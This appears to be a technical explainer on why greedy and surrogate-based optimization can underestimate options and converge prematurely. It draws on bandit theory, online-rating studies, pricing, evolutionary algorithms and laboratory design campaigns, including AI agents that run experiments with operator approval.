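An ordinary average treats three results the same as twelve, which might seem to explain the bias. A Bayesian learner accounts for the number of results. Suppose it knows that the true values of many options follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After *n* results from an option, it estimates the option's value as their average multiplied by *n*/(*n* + *σ*²), where *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise. If *σ* is 5, this factor is 0.11 for three results and 0.32 for twelve.

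Denrell proves that such beliefs are unbiased when averaged over all options, whatever the rule for further tests. The learner's belief after the first stage is the best forecast of the belief after the second. If the learner could predict that more tests would lower that belief on average, they would have lowered it already.

Most of these learners still end up with a belief below the true average of all options. In Denrell's simulations of the same plan, with ten more tests after a good start and one more after a bad start, beliefs were negative in 53.4% of cases when the noise standard deviation was 1, and in 57.7% with stronger noise. Denrell gives the noise variance in the second case as 5, but an exact calculation gives 55.9% at that variance and 57.7% at a standard deviation of 5, so the 5 is probably a standard deviation.

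Most learners can hold beliefs that are too low without moving the average, because the errors differ in size. Learners with bad starts have few results, so their beliefs stay close to zero, while learners with good starts have more results and form stronger beliefs. Many slightly negative beliefs then balance fewer, more strongly positive ones.

The beliefs are also unbiased only on average across all the options. Suppose an option from the same population has a true value of 5, and the learner sees one result for it, with a noise standard deviation of 1. The belief is half of that result, so it averages 2.5. A cautious estimate is reasonable because options this good are very rare, but the belief about this one is much too low. A Gaussian process with noisy measurements pulls its predictions towards the prior mean in the same way. Even with a correct prior, it tends to underrate the exceptional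 designs that a campaign is looking for until it has enough data on them.

### Online ratings

The same thing can happen when many people each contribute one result. On a review site, a product's average rating influences how many people buy it, and some buyers then rate it. A product whose early ratings are low by chance attracts fewer buyers, so it gets fewer of the later ratings that would raise its average. Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues call this the collective hot stove effect.

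Their first study, *How Endogenous Crowd Formation Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2018), analyzed more than 80 million online ratings and found that items with high averages attracted more new ratings than items with low averages. Simulations showed that this pattern is enough to make average ratings too low. An experiment and further analyses of the rating data found the predicted bias. It was strongest for items with few ratings, so these items ranked lower by average rating than their quality deserved.

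The follow-up, *The Collective Hot Stove Effect* (2023), added an online experiment and extended the analysis to more than 160 million ratings from Amazon, Yelp, Goodreads and Weedmaps.

The experiments matter because it is hard to separate this effect from others using ratings data alone. A product may have a low average and few ratings because it is bad and people avoid it. People may also copy earlier ratings. *When Sheep Shop* (Lederrey, 2018) used a natural experiment, an undesigned situation that resembles a controlled trial, to isolate the effect of a beer's first rating on later ones. The influence was still noticeable after 20 or more ratings. Copying can preserve a lucky start as well as an unlucky one, so it doesn't by itself explain averages that are too low. But it could make an unlucky start last longer than the collective hot stove effect predicts, because later ratings are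 no longer independent.

### Designs with no data at all

The results above concern options tested at least once. Most designs in a large space lie in unvisited regions, so they have no average and their predictions come entirely from the surrogate's extrapolation. Those predictions can be too high or too low, and neither the covariance formula nor Nie's theorem gives the direction of the error.

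The two kinds of error also have different causes. Uneven repeats produce a bias only when measurements are noisy, and Denrell's formula gives a bias of zero when *σ* is zero. The surrogate can be badly wrong about an unmeasured design even if every measurement is exact, as Yeh's first surrogate was about the alumina design D18.

A campaign that measures each design at most once avoids the bias from uneven repeats, even if its measurements are noisy. Each design is chosen before its result is known, so the result is right in expectation whatever rule was used to choose it. If the campaign picks the design with the highest noisy result, that result will still overestimate the design's true value on average. The campaign can also miss better designs that it never measured.

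More tests of an unlucky option bring its average closer to the truth, but more tests of the same few designs do little to improve the surrogate's predictions for a distant region. Those predictions depend on the assumed similarity between designs there and the tested ones. The conditional likelihood correction cannot help in such a region either, because it needs at least one result from the option it estimates.

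## When a greedy loop never recovers

A campaign of a few dozen rounds may end before its surrogate has corrected an underestimate. Under greedy selection, the correction may never come, however many rounds the campaign runs. We can see why by indefinitely extending the earlier three-round example, in which a learner tests two options once each and then picks greedily.

Suppose option 1 succeeds 60% of the time and option 2 succeeds 50% of the time. If option 1 fails its first test and option 2 passes, their averages are 0 and 1. Option 2's average can fall after that, but it can never reach 0 because it always includes the first success. Greedy selection therefore tests option 2 forever.

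This start has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. One learner in five loses an average of 0.1 successes per test for as long as testing continues, so the expected regret over *T* rounds is at least 0.02*T*. Regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds is called linear. A rule that learns properly has sublinear regret, meaning its average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

### More starting data and a little optimism

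An obvious remedy is to test each option more often before the greedy phase begins, but the loop can get trapped even if option 1 passes some of its starting tests, because a much milder run of bad luck is enough. If option 1 had to fail every starting test, ten tests would cut the probability of the trap to about 1 in 10,000.

Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, study customers who arrive one at a time, read all the earlier reviews of two products and buy the one that looks better. If each product starts with *N* reviews and the gap between the products is at most about 1/√*N*, the probability that nobody ever buys the better one is at least proportional to 1/√*N*. While the gap stays within that limit, a hundred times as many starting reviews lowers this bound only tenfold. With a wider gap Δ, the bound falls exponentially in *N*Δ², so starting data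 gives much better protection when the options clearly differ.

The proof combines two pieces of luck.

- The better product's starting average lands slightly below the worse product's true mean. The probability of this does not shrink as *N* grows, because the gap is no larger than the typical error in the average.
- The worse product's average never dips below a level just under its true mean. The probability of this is at least proportional to the distance between that level and the mean, which is about 1/√*N*.

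The two events involve reviews of different products, so they are independent and their probabilities multiply. When both happen, the better product always looks worse, so it gets no new reviews that could change its average.

A small amount of optimism doesn't eliminate the risk that a greedy loop never recovers. Banihashem and colleagues let each customer value a product anywhere within √(*η*/*n*) of its average review, where *n* is its number of reviews and *η* sets the width of the range. For any fixed *η*, the probability of failure stays above a positive bound that does not depend on how many customers arrive and shrinks exponentially as *η* grows. The standard exploration rule UCB1 avoids this problem because its *η* grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

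Pessimistic customers face the same lower bound on failure as neutral ones. But a small share of optimists helps everyone, because their purchases produce the reviews other customers read.

A greedy learner can also get stuck when its prior beliefs are correct. Suppose the options' true values lie between 0 and 1, and the learner knows the distribution they come from. If option 1's expected value exceeds option 2's by δ, there is at least a δ probability that the learner never tries option 2. With expected values of 0.6 and 0.5, that probability is at least 10%.

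The proof tracks how much better the learner expects option 1 to be than option 2. This expected difference starts at δ and stays there on average as results arrive, because a learner with correct beliefs cannot predict which way its own estimate will move. The difference must be zero or less when the learner first tries option 2, and it is at most 1 if the learner never does. For the average to equal δ, the probability that the learner never tries option 2 must therefore be at least δ.

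This argument holds even when the two values are correlated, so a learner that generalizes from one option to the other can still get stuck. It also extends to a whole region of a design space. If the expected value of some design outside the region exceeds the expected value of the region's best design by δ, there is a probability of at least δ that greedy selection never enters the region.

Banihashem and colleagues state a stronger version that compares the region's best design with the best design outside it, but it cannot hold in general. Suppose the region contains one option with a known value of 0.51, and outside it are 100 options with values drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The best of the 100 has an expected value of 0.99, so the stronger version implies that greedy selection avoids the known option at least 48% of the time. But greedy selection always picks the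 known option first, because each of the others has an expected value of 0.5.

### Decoys

Some kinds of generalization keep greedy selection from getting stuck on a worse option. For example, if a learner knows that two options' success rates add up to 1, it can estimate both by testing either one. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) identifies which problems have this protection.

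They assume a finite set of designs and a finite class of models. Each model assigns a value to every design and has a single best design. One model is true, but which one is unknown. A measurement returns a design's true value plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. In each round, greedy selection finds the model with the best least-squares fit to the results and measures that model's best design.

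Their theorem uses two definitions, in which *f*\* is the true model and *a*\* is its best design:

- **Self-identifiability.** A suboptimal design is self-identifiable if it is also suboptimal in every model in the class that gives it its true value. A problem is self-identifiable if all its suboptimal designs are.
- **Decoy.** A decoy is a model *f*ᵈ in the class, with best design *a*ᵈ, such that *f*ᵈ(*a*ᵈ) = *f*\*(*a*ᵈ) < *f*\*(*a*\*). In other words, the decoy is exactly right about its own favourite design, and that design is not truly the best.

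A problem is self-identifiable exactly when the true model has no decoy in the class.

The simplest example has two designs and two models:

| | Value of A | Value of B | Best design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 2 | 1 | A |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 1 | B |

Both models predict 1 for B, so only the results for A can distinguish them. Model 2 fits better when A's average is below 1.25, the midpoint between the models' predictions for A, 2 and 0.5.

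Suppose Model 1 is true and the campaign starts with one measurement of each design. A's first result has a 23% chance of falling below 1.25. If it does, greedy selection adopts Model 2 and measures B. Both models predict that B returns 1 on average, so no result from B can favour either model. The campaign therefore measures B forever and loses 1 per round. Even if A's first result is above 1.25, later results can pull its average below that threshold. The probability that A's average ever falls below 1.25, including on the first result, is about 31%.

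Now suppose Model 2 is true. If A's first result is above 1.25, greedy selection adopts Model 1 and measures A again. Under Model 2, A's results average 0.5, so its running average soon drops below 1.25 and the campaign moves to B for good. On average, the campaign measures A only 1.45 times, including the starting measurement. Greedy selection therefore soon corrects an overestimate of A, and only an underestimate can last.

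The earlier campaign with six designs also ended on a decoy, since its surrogate was exactly right about B but underrated C.

### The theorem and its proof

Slivkins and colleagues prove that greedy selection has sublinear regret from any starting data if the true model has no decoy, and linear expected regret from some starting data if it has one.

If there is no decoy, the expected regret after *t* rounds is at most the number of starting rounds plus a multiple of (*K*/Γ)² log *t*, where Γ is the value for the true model.

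1. Suppose greedy selection has measured a suboptimal design many times. Its average is then very likely to be within Γ/2 of its true value.
2. Any model that is wrong about this design is wrong by at least Γ, so it misses the average by at least Γ/2. Its total squared error grows with every further measurement.
3. The true model's error grows much more slowly, so least squares eventually rejects every model that is wrong about this design.
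4. The remaining models give the design its true value. By self-identifiability, the design is suboptimal in all of them, so greedy selection stops choosing it.

If there is a decoy and the campaign starts with one measurement of each design, there is a positive probability that greedy selection measures the decoy's favourite design in every later round.

1. The starting result for every other design happens to fall within Γ/2 of the decoy's prediction, with Γ now taken for the decoy.
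2. The running average for the decoy's favourite always stays within Γ/2 of its true value, which the decoy predicts correctly.

The decoy then fits every average better than any other model. Greedy selection measures the design the decoy ranks highest, which leaves the averages of the other designs unchanged, so the decoy still fits best in the next round. The events are independent because they involve different designs, and their joint probability is at least exp(−*cK*/Γ²) for some constant *c*.

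This lower bound can be very small. With ten designs and Γ = 0.1, *K*/Γ² is 1,000. The true probability may be much higher, as the 31% in the two-design example suggests, but the theorem doesn't give its size. Slivkins and colleagues acknowledge that the failure probability may be very low and list stronger guarantees for particular problems as future work. Regret can also grow linearly while the loss per round is small, so a "failed" campaign may have found a design nearly as good as the best.

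The theorem also assumes that the class contains the true model. Real surrogates often violate this assumption, as the straight line fitted to peaked results did earlier. A campaign can then get stuck even without a decoy in the class, because the class may contain no model that correctly predicts the results for the design the campaign keeps measuring.

For infinite classes, Slivkins and colleagues have a partial result that still requires a finite set of designs. Greedy selection succeeds if knowing a suboptimal design's value to within a margin ε is enough to rule it out, and fails if some decoy remains in the class after any small enough change. Some problems meet neither condition.

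The failure proof starts with one measurement of every design, so it needs unlucky noise. Most engineering campaigns instead use exact simulations and leave nearly all designs unmeasured. When some designs are unmeasured, a decoy can fit all the data perfectly without any noise. Once that decoy is the fitted model, each exact measurement of the design it predicts to be best matches its prediction.

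Greedy selection's success on problems without a decoy is less impressive than it may seem, because almost any sensible rule would also succeed on them. Slivkins and colleagues show that on these problems, any rule is guaranteed sublinear regret if it never picks a design after the data has determined its value and shown it to be suboptimal.

### Linear and smooth problems

Decoys turn out to be common. Take a mixture with two additives, each set to high (+1) or low (−1), whose value is a weighted sum of the two settings. The true weights are 0.75 and 0.25. A decoy with weights of 0.25 and −0.25 gives these predictions:

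| Additive 1 | Additive 2 | True value | Decoy's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | 1 | 0 |
| High | Low | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Low | High | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Low | Low | −1 | 0 |

The decoy predicts that high-low is the best mixture, and its prediction of 0.5 for that mixture is correct. Repeated measurements of high-low give only the difference between the two weights, which is 0.5 in both the decoy and the true model. This leaves one equation with two unknowns, so the measurements can't show that additive 2 is beneficial. Slivkins and colleagues prove that almost all linear problems with two or more variables have a decoy when the possible weights lie on a regular grid.

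In a Lipschitz problem, the only assumption is a limit on how fast the value can change between similar designs. For almost any suboptimal design with a positive value, there is a decoy that predicts it to be the best. The decoy predicts that design's value correctly, and its predictions for other designs fall away as steeply as the limit allows. A campaign on a continuous surface can settle on a local peak in the same way.

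Quadratic problems have decoys too, but some are nearly harmless. If the true curve is 1 − (*x* − 0.5)², which peaks at 0.5 with a height of 1, then a curve of the same shape that peaks at 0.4 with a height of 0.99 is a decoy. A campaign stuck at 0.4 loses only 0.01 per round. Decoys that peak further away cause larger losses.

### Why varied contexts help

In a contextual problem, the learner sees a circumstance it did not choose before each decision, such as the day's humidity or a customer's history, and the best choice can depend on that circumstance. If these contexts vary enough, a linear problem has no decoys.

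Suppose the mixing equipment varies slightly from day to day in the additive example. On some days the high-low mixture comes out as (1.1, −1), and on others as (1, −0.9). The true values are 0.575 and 0.525, but the decoy predicts 0.525 and 0.475, so it is now wrong on both days. With enough measurements to average out the noise, the campaign has two different equations, whose only solution is the true weights, 0.75 and 0.25. The optimizer therefore learns the effect of additive 2 without ever choosing to set it high.

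Slivkins and colleagues prove this for any number of variables, provided that each option's contexts vary in every direction independently of the other options' contexts. Very small variations are enough in principle, but learning is slower. In earlier work on contexts with random noise of size σ, the regret bound for greedy selection is proportional to √*T*/σ, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving σ doubles the bound.

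The variation helps only if it provides information about the unknown part of the problem. If one mixture contains an ingredient that no other mixture uses, varying the others provides no information about that ingredient. A decoy can assign the ingredient too low a value, and greedy selection will then never try it. Varied contexts also don't solve the problem in Lipschitz settings, where decoys remain the usual case, because no formula connects the results to distant, unmeasured designs.

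### Prices that teach nothing

Researchers in control and pricing had already found such traps in particular problems, and they call the failure incomplete learning. *Iterated least squares in multiperiod control* (Lai and Robbins, 1982) studied it in a controller that repeatedly estimates how a system responds and acts on the latest estimate. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2012) and den Boer and Zwart (2014) showed that greedy pricing can fail in the same way. According to Banihashem and colleagues, this earlier work proves only that the probability of failure is positive, and it starts greedy selection from just one or two observations.

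A seller can get trapped at the wrong price when sales at that price match its mistaken beliefs. Suppose the seller believes that a customer buys at price *p* with probability 1 − 0.1*p*. The best price would then be 5, which sells half the time and earns 2.50 per customer. If the true probability is 0.75 − 0.05*p*, a price of 5 also sells half the time, as the seller expects. But the best price is 7.50, which would earn 2.81 per customer.

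*Multi-Product Dynamic Pricing in High-Dimensions with Heterogeneous Price Sensitivity* (2019) defines an uninformative price as one at which all the candidate models give the same purchase probabilities. When such a price is also optimal for one of the models, every pricing rule has a worst-case regret of at least order √*T*. The reason, according to *Structured Dynamic Pricing* (2023), is that a seller who wants to learn quickly has to charge other prices, which costs money if the uninformative price is the best one. In the long run, this loss is still smaller than the linear regret of a seller who gets stuck.

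Rules that account for the value of information can also get stuck. *Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Bidding in Truckload Markets* (2018) examines the knowledge gradient, a rule that considers how much the seller would learn from each price. When two candidate models cross at an uninformative price, the seller can hold a belief under which the rule still chooses that price. The seller learns nothing from the sale, so the belief stays the same and the rule chooses the same price again.

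Changing circumstances can protect a greedy seller, much as varied contexts do. *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026) describes a result by den Boer and Zwart for a seller with limited stock and repeated selling seasons. The best price depends on the remaining stock, so the seller's prices keep changing, which lets a slightly modified greedy policy learn the demand curve.

The paper finds a similar effect for a retailer that bids for advertising. Once its plan tells it to bid zero, the retailer learns nothing more about how customers respond to its advertisements. A single positive bid is enough to restart the learning.

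### Planning a few measurements ahead

Greedy selection optimizes only the next step. A learner with several decisions to make has a reason to explore, because an early discovery can improve its later choices. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) ask whether this incentive is enough to prevent permanent failure. In their model, a series of people each make *m* choices in a row between two options with unknown success rates. Each person sees all the earlier results, starts from the same prior beliefs and plans those *m* choices optimally. Trying an option slightly reduces a person's payoff, and a person can skip a turn.

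The group still fails with positive probability for any fixed *m*, and its expected regret is linear. This holds whether people care about the total, the best or the worst of their results.

People permanently stop choosing the better option when its first few results are so bad that even a run of successes within one person's turn would not make it the favourite. Suppose each person chooses three times and expects option 1 to succeed at least 60% of the time. Option 2 starts with a uniform prior, which treats all success rates as equally likely. After two failures its expected success rate is 25%, and two successes in a row would raise that only to 50%. Nobody therefore has a reason to test it, although a learner with a long enough future would.

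A design programme could have the same problem if it passed from team to team, each with a small budget and a need to show its own results.

The proof's lower bound on the failure probability shrinks exponentially as *m* grows, but how the actual probability changes with *m* is an open question. The group can also avoid failure in some special cases, such as when trying an option carries no penalty, skipping is not allowed, and only a person's best result counts. A person who succeeds on the first try then has nothing left to gain, and if that person chooses at random from then on, the group keeps testing both options.

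## Premature convergence in design campaigns

A real campaign has a fixed budget, so engineers cannot watch it lose value forever. Instead, they see a plateau, where new measurements stop improving on the best design so far. One cause is *premature convergence*, in which a campaign settles on a design or region while better ones remain unmeasured.

### What else can cause a plateau

A campaign also stops improving when it has found the best design. Its records can look the same as those of a campaign that converged prematurely, because in both cases the design the surrogate ranks highest keeps performing as predicted.

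A campaign can also run out of budget before it converges. More rounds of the same procedure would then help, whereas a prematurely converged campaign would keep returning to the same region of the design space. *ShapeBench* describes its results for a wing with 38 variables as the best designs found in the time available, not as converged ones.

Sometimes the optimization algorithm fails to find the surrogate's highest prediction. In a ShapeBench task on wing cross-sections, the designs from four optimizers had predicted lift-to-drag ratios between 255 and 364. A gradient-based method then refined each design, and all four ended near 360 with almost the same shape. The weaker designs came from unfinished searches, and more computing improved them without new measurements.

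### A better aircraft that three optimizers missed

ShapeBench reports a clear case of premature convergence in the design of a blended-wing aircraft, whose body and wings merge into one shape. Nine numbers set the aircraft's outline. A neural network called BlendedNet scored every design and was never retrained, so its scores served as measurements.

The researchers set two versions of the task, one to minimize skin friction averaged over five flight conditions and the other to maximize the ratio of lift to skin friction. Because lift was fixed in each condition, less friction also meant a higher ratio, so the two versions should have led to the same aircraft.

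Four optimizers were run on both tasks, minimizing friction and maximizing the ratio. Three of them, a particle swarm, CMA-ES and ShapeEvolve (in which a language model proposes designs), did much worse on the second. When minimizing friction, these three reached about 0.0043, which corresponds to a ratio of about 48, but when maximizing the ratio they reached only about 46. Their ratio runs levelled off before the budget ended, and none of them visited the better region.

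The researchers then restarted these three optimizers close to the best designs from their own friction runs, with three runs each. All three now ended in the better region. This showed that they could identify and refine the better design once they were near it, so the researchers concluded that the problem was exploration.

The test doesn't show how long a random start would have needed to get there, and it relied on a hint from the friction runs that an ordinary campaign wouldn't have. The reason for the trap is also unclear. The researchers suggest that the ratio creates a more complex landscape, but a particle swarm and CMA-ES use only the order of the scores, and the two versions should rank designs in almost the same order.

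"Better" here refers to BlendedNet's friction score, which leaves out pressure drag. When the researchers added pressure drag, all the optimizers converged on a stubby aircraft with implausibly low total drag.

The fourth optimizer, Bayesian optimization, uses a Gaussian process and accounts for its uncertainty. It reached the better region without a restart, although its final designs were slightly worse than the best ones. On another cross-section task, with six lift targets, Bayesian optimization got stuck on a thicker shape with more drag, while four other methods converged on a thin one. Agreement between methods is encouraging but doesn't prove that they have found the best design, since three methods also converged on the worse blended wing.

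A plateau is easier to diagnose when the best possible result is known. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, built a robot that mixes red, yellow and blue dye with water to match a target's light absorption. They made each target by measuring a random mixture, so a match always existed. Each campaign tested 48 mixtures, of which the first 12 were random and Bayesian optimization chose the other 36.

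Bayesian optimization matched the first two targets after 21 and 34 mixtures but missed the third. Its later mixtures for that target were almost all red, and its final error was about five times that of the first campaign. An AI agent running on the model Claude Opus 5 matched the third target with its 11th mixture, after starting with equal parts of the four liquids and then trying each liquid alone. Qin and colleagues think Bayesian optimization had settled in a narrow region. Each method had only one run per target, so chance could explain some of the difference, and a longer campaign might have moved out of that region.

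### Searching a fitted curve for its lowest point

Jones (2001), in *A Taxonomy of Global Optimization Methods Based on Response Surfaces*, shows step by step how sensible-looking methods converge on the wrong design. Each example minimizes a function of one design variable. The methods use greedy selection, so they always measure the design at the lowest point of the fitted curve.

The simplest version fits a quadratic curve by least squares. In Jones's example, the true function has two valleys, and the search starts with eight measurements. The quadratic's lowest point is in neither valley. Measuring there barely changes the curve, so its lowest point hardly moves and further rounds bring no improvement. A quadratic has only one bend, so it can't fit two valleys even with more data.

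Jones then replaces the quadratic with a cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes through every measurement. On the same function, the spline's lowest point is close to the valley on the right. By the third round the method has located the bottom of that valley very accurately, but it never searches the deeper valley on the left.

The spline can also fail to find even a local minimum. Suppose the measured values at settings 0, 1 and 2 are 2, 1 and 2. By symmetry, the spline is lowest at setting 1, which the campaign has already measured, so measuring it again adds nothing. The true function might fall to 0.2 at setting 1.3 before rising again. Jones gives an example of this kind and notes that in practice the spline's lowest point would rarely fall exactly on a measured design. But a rule that stops the campaign when that point is close enough to a measured design would have the same effect.

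A partial remedy is to measure just to the left and right of the apparent optimum, which makes the spline's slope there match the true slope. In the example with three measurements, a lower value at 1.05 would tilt the curve and move its lowest point to the right. When Jones adds this step, the method then finds the bottom of the valley.

On another function, the corrected curve sends the search past the bottom of the valley, and the new measurement is no better than the old one. Continuing would still lead to the bottom, so one round without improvement isn't a good reason to stop. Jones describes an algorithm by Alexandrov and colleagues that searches only within a limited distance of the current best design and reduces that distance after each failure. They proved that it converges to a point where the slope is zero.

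A point with zero slope may still be a poor design. In Jones's last example of these methods, the spline's lowest point is a design that the campaign has already measured, and the true slope there is zero. The design would pass every check so far, but the function keeps decreasing on one side of it.

Jones built these functions to make the methods fail, so the examples show how the methods can fail but not how often they do. The same methods can be very efficient at improving a design toward a local optimum.

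### What a guarantee would cost

None of the methods above deliberately returns to neglected parts of the space. Jones cites a theorem by Törn and Žilinskas that a method is guaranteed to find the optimum of every continuous function only if its measurements are dense, meaning that every region, however small, eventually receives a measurement.

Suppose a method searching a function never measures inside one small region. Changing the function only inside that region, by adding a narrow dip that goes lower than every other point, doesn't affect any of the method's measurements. The method therefore makes the same choices and never finds the dip. So any method that leaves a region unvisited fails on some continuous function.

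Dense measurements are also sufficient. Some of them eventually fall very close to the best design, and because the function is continuous, their values are close to the best value.

This guarantee is of little practical use. Testing ten settings for each of the blended wing's nine variables would require a billion designs, and a dip could still lie between them. Jones calls this kind of convergence "rather trivial" and concludes from the theorem only that a method seeking the global optimum needs some feature that makes it return, from time to time, to parts of the space it has relatively neglected.

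The theorem covers every continuous function, but an engineer often knows more about the function than that it is continuous. Suppose the engineer wants a high lift-to-drag ratio, and the ratio can change by at most 5 for each unit of distance between designs. If the best wing so far has a ratio of 30 and another has a ratio of 20, no wing within two units of the second can beat 30, so the engineer can skip that region without missing a better wing. If the assumed limit is too low, though, the engineer may rule out a region that contains the best wing.

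### A search that narrows too quickly

Premature convergence also affects evolutionary methods that have no surrogate to predict the values of designs. An *estimation of distribution algorithm* draws a group of designs from a probability distribution, measures them all, and fits a new distribution to the best, from which it draws the next group. The algorithm therefore also chooses its own training data, but it learns where good designs are likely to be rather than the value of each design.

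For example, an algorithm might sample a very large group of designs from a normal distribution over one variable, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If design quality rises linearly with that variable, the better half that the algorithm keeps is the upper half of the distribution.

- The mean of the upper half is √(2/π), or 0.80.
- The average of the squared settings is still 1, so the variance is 1 − 2/π = 0.36, and the standard deviation is 0.60.

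In each round, the mean rises by 0.80 of the current standard deviation, and the standard deviation falls to 0.60 of its previous value.

| Round | Mean | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1.57 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 1.74 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.01 |

The steps form a geometric series with the sum 0.80/(1 − 0.60), or about 2 standard deviations. If the best design is five standard deviations from the start, the search stops less than halfway there, even though every measurement was exact and every step went in the right direction.

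The best of 1,000 first-round designs would lie about 3.2 standard deviations up the slope, so the search would end up concentrated on designs worse than one it had already measured.

Stricter selection helps less than one might expect. *SN-EDA* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas for any share τ of designs that the algorithm keeps. If *z* is the cutoff, in standard deviations above the mean, and φ(*z*) is the height of the standard normal curve at *z*, then each round moves the mean by λ = φ(*z*)/τ standard deviations and multiplies the variance by *c* = 1 + *z*λ − λ². Over all rounds, the mean moves a total of λ/(1 − √*c*) initial standard deviations.

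| Share kept | Move per round | Remaining spread | Total distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.84 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 2.0 |
| 35% | 1.06 | 0.54 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.41 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 0.31 | 3.9 |

Keeping fewer designs makes each step longer but also narrows the distribution faster. With several variables, the spread shrinks only in the direction of improvement, where it is needed for further progress.

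Researchers in evolutionary computation have studied premature convergence for more than two decades. *Mathematical modelling of UMDAc algorithm with tournament selection* (González, Lozano and Larrañaga, 2002) analyses how UMDAc behaves on linear and quadratic functions. *An Analysis of Iterated Density Estimation and Sampling in the UMDAc Algorithm* (Grahl, Minner and Rothlauf) derives the effect of repeated refitting when the algorithm keeps only the best designs and the function always rises in one direction. Such functions are a common model of a search that is still far from the optimum.

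Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the shape of the fitted distribution. Most of the selected designs lie near the cutoff, with a long tail towards better values. A normal distribution is symmetric, so fitting one to these designs loses the tail and gives too little probability to even better designs. The effect resembles that of a surrogate model that underestimates the designs in the region the search needs to explore.

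Widening the distribution after every round can keep the search moving. When the algorithm keeps the better half of its samples, this requires multiplying the variance by at least 2.75 each time. A constant multiplier that large slows the search near an optimum, so practical algorithms adjust the width as they go.

Zhang and colleagues instead sample from a skewed distribution, with a longer tail in the direction the search has been moving. In theory, this raises the total distance the search can travel from 2.28 to 4.12 standard deviations when the algorithm keeps the best 35%. On 24 benchmark functions, the method improved the basic algorithm significantly in five of six settings, with large gains when the search started far from the optimum. It still did worse than CMA-ES, which also corrects the distribution's width.

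### How one failure lowers predictions for its neighbours

A measurement sometimes returns no value because a simulation crashes or an instrument can't read the sample. Many optimization programs need a number for every design, so a common workaround is to record a very bad value. The surrogate then generalizes from this value as if it were a real result.

Consider a search for a liquid with a low contact angle, which is the angle between a droplet's edge and the surface it sits on. Suppose a Gaussian process starts with a mean prediction of 80°. An ordinary poor result might be 90°, while a failure might go into the data as 180°, the largest possible angle. The update rule from the first section then gives these predictions for other mixtures:

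| Correlation with the measured mixture | After a real result of 90° | After a failure recorded as 180° |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 89° | 170° |
| 0.5 | 85° | 130° |
| 0.1 | 81° | 90° |

The recorded failure lowers the prediction for a mixture whose correlation with the measured one is 0.1 by as much as the real result would lower the prediction for the measured mixture itself. The predicted standard deviation also shrinks near the failure, as it would after any measurement, which reduces any exploration bonus there. The surrogate therefore predicts poor results, with low uncertainty, for mixtures that nobody has successfully tested.

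This happened in a laboratory experiment reported in *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026). Their AI agent sets up and supervises Bayesian optimization campaigns, in this case on a robot that mixes liquids and measures their contact angles. The goal was a mixture of ethanol, water and the detergent SDS with a contact angle within 1° of 65°. The campaign's program recorded every failure as 180°.

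One proposed mixture contained 60% ethanol, which the robot could not make because its stock solutions and well volumes limited it to about 50%. After the program recorded 180° for this mixture, all eight suggestions that followed contained less than 20% ethanol.

In two other failures, the software couldn't find the droplet's outline because a backlight had shifted slightly. Both mixtures contained 30% to 36% ethanol and were close to the best results at that stage, but the surrogate learned that they were extremely bad.

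When the agent reviewed the results, it identified the 180° entries as the problem. It had already lowered the ethanol limit to 50%, with the operator's approval. It now proposed a new campaign that would start from the 18 valid results and retry a failed measurement up to twice. If the retries also failed, the optimizer would receive no value for that mixture. The plan therefore limited the search to exclude mixtures that the robot couldn't make, and left out values only when the camera couldn't read a mixture. If the agent had left out both without setting a limit, the optimizer might have proposed impossible mixtures again.

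The best angle fell from 71.4° at the start to 68.1° in the new campaign. The agent's last experiment used the highest possible ethanol concentration and the best SDS level so far, which gave 67.8°. The best mixture was therefore at the ethanol limit, on the side of the space that the 60% entry had made look worst. Möller and colleagues ran no parallel campaign without the false entries, so the size of the loss is unknown. It may have been small, because the agent concluded that these ingredients probably couldn't reach 65° at all.

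### Crashes that hide a whole family of designs

Failures can also leave a campaign with too little data to choose a region sensibly. *Feasible-First Exploration for Constrained ML Deployment Optimization in Crash-Prone Hierarchical Search Spaces* (Lysenstøen, 2026) studies this problem for image-recognition models that must run within strict time and memory limits. Each design combines one of five model families with a number format, the software that runs the model and a batch size, and many combinations crash or exceed a limit.

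Lysenstøen calculates the chance that a particular family appears among the successful results of a random starting sample. With five equally likely families and a crash rate of 60%, each trial has a probability of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 of returning a result for that family. The probability that at least one of ten trials does so is

1 − (1 − 0.08)¹⁰ ≈ 0.57

Without crashes, the chance that ten trials return a result for the best of the five families would be 0.89. With crashes, reaching 0.89 would take 27 trials, and ten trials have only about a 3% chance of returning results for all five families. If the best family is missing, the surrogate has no data on it, and a search that concentrates on the families with good results may never try it. Lysenstøen calls this "premature exploitation".

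The formula assumes that every family crashes equally often. If the best family crashes 80% of the time, its chance of appearing falls to 34%.

Lysenstøen's remedy is a separate first stage that searches for designs that run within the limits, switching often between families. TPE, a standard optimizer, then continues from those results. If a setting fails three times in a row, the first stage blacklists it for eight trials and then allows it again, so a run of failures can't exclude it permanently.

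Lysenstøen compared this method with TPE alone on five types of graphics processor, counting how many runs discovered the best model family.

| Processor | With the first stage | TPE alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| A100 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| L4 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| T4 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| RTX 5080 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

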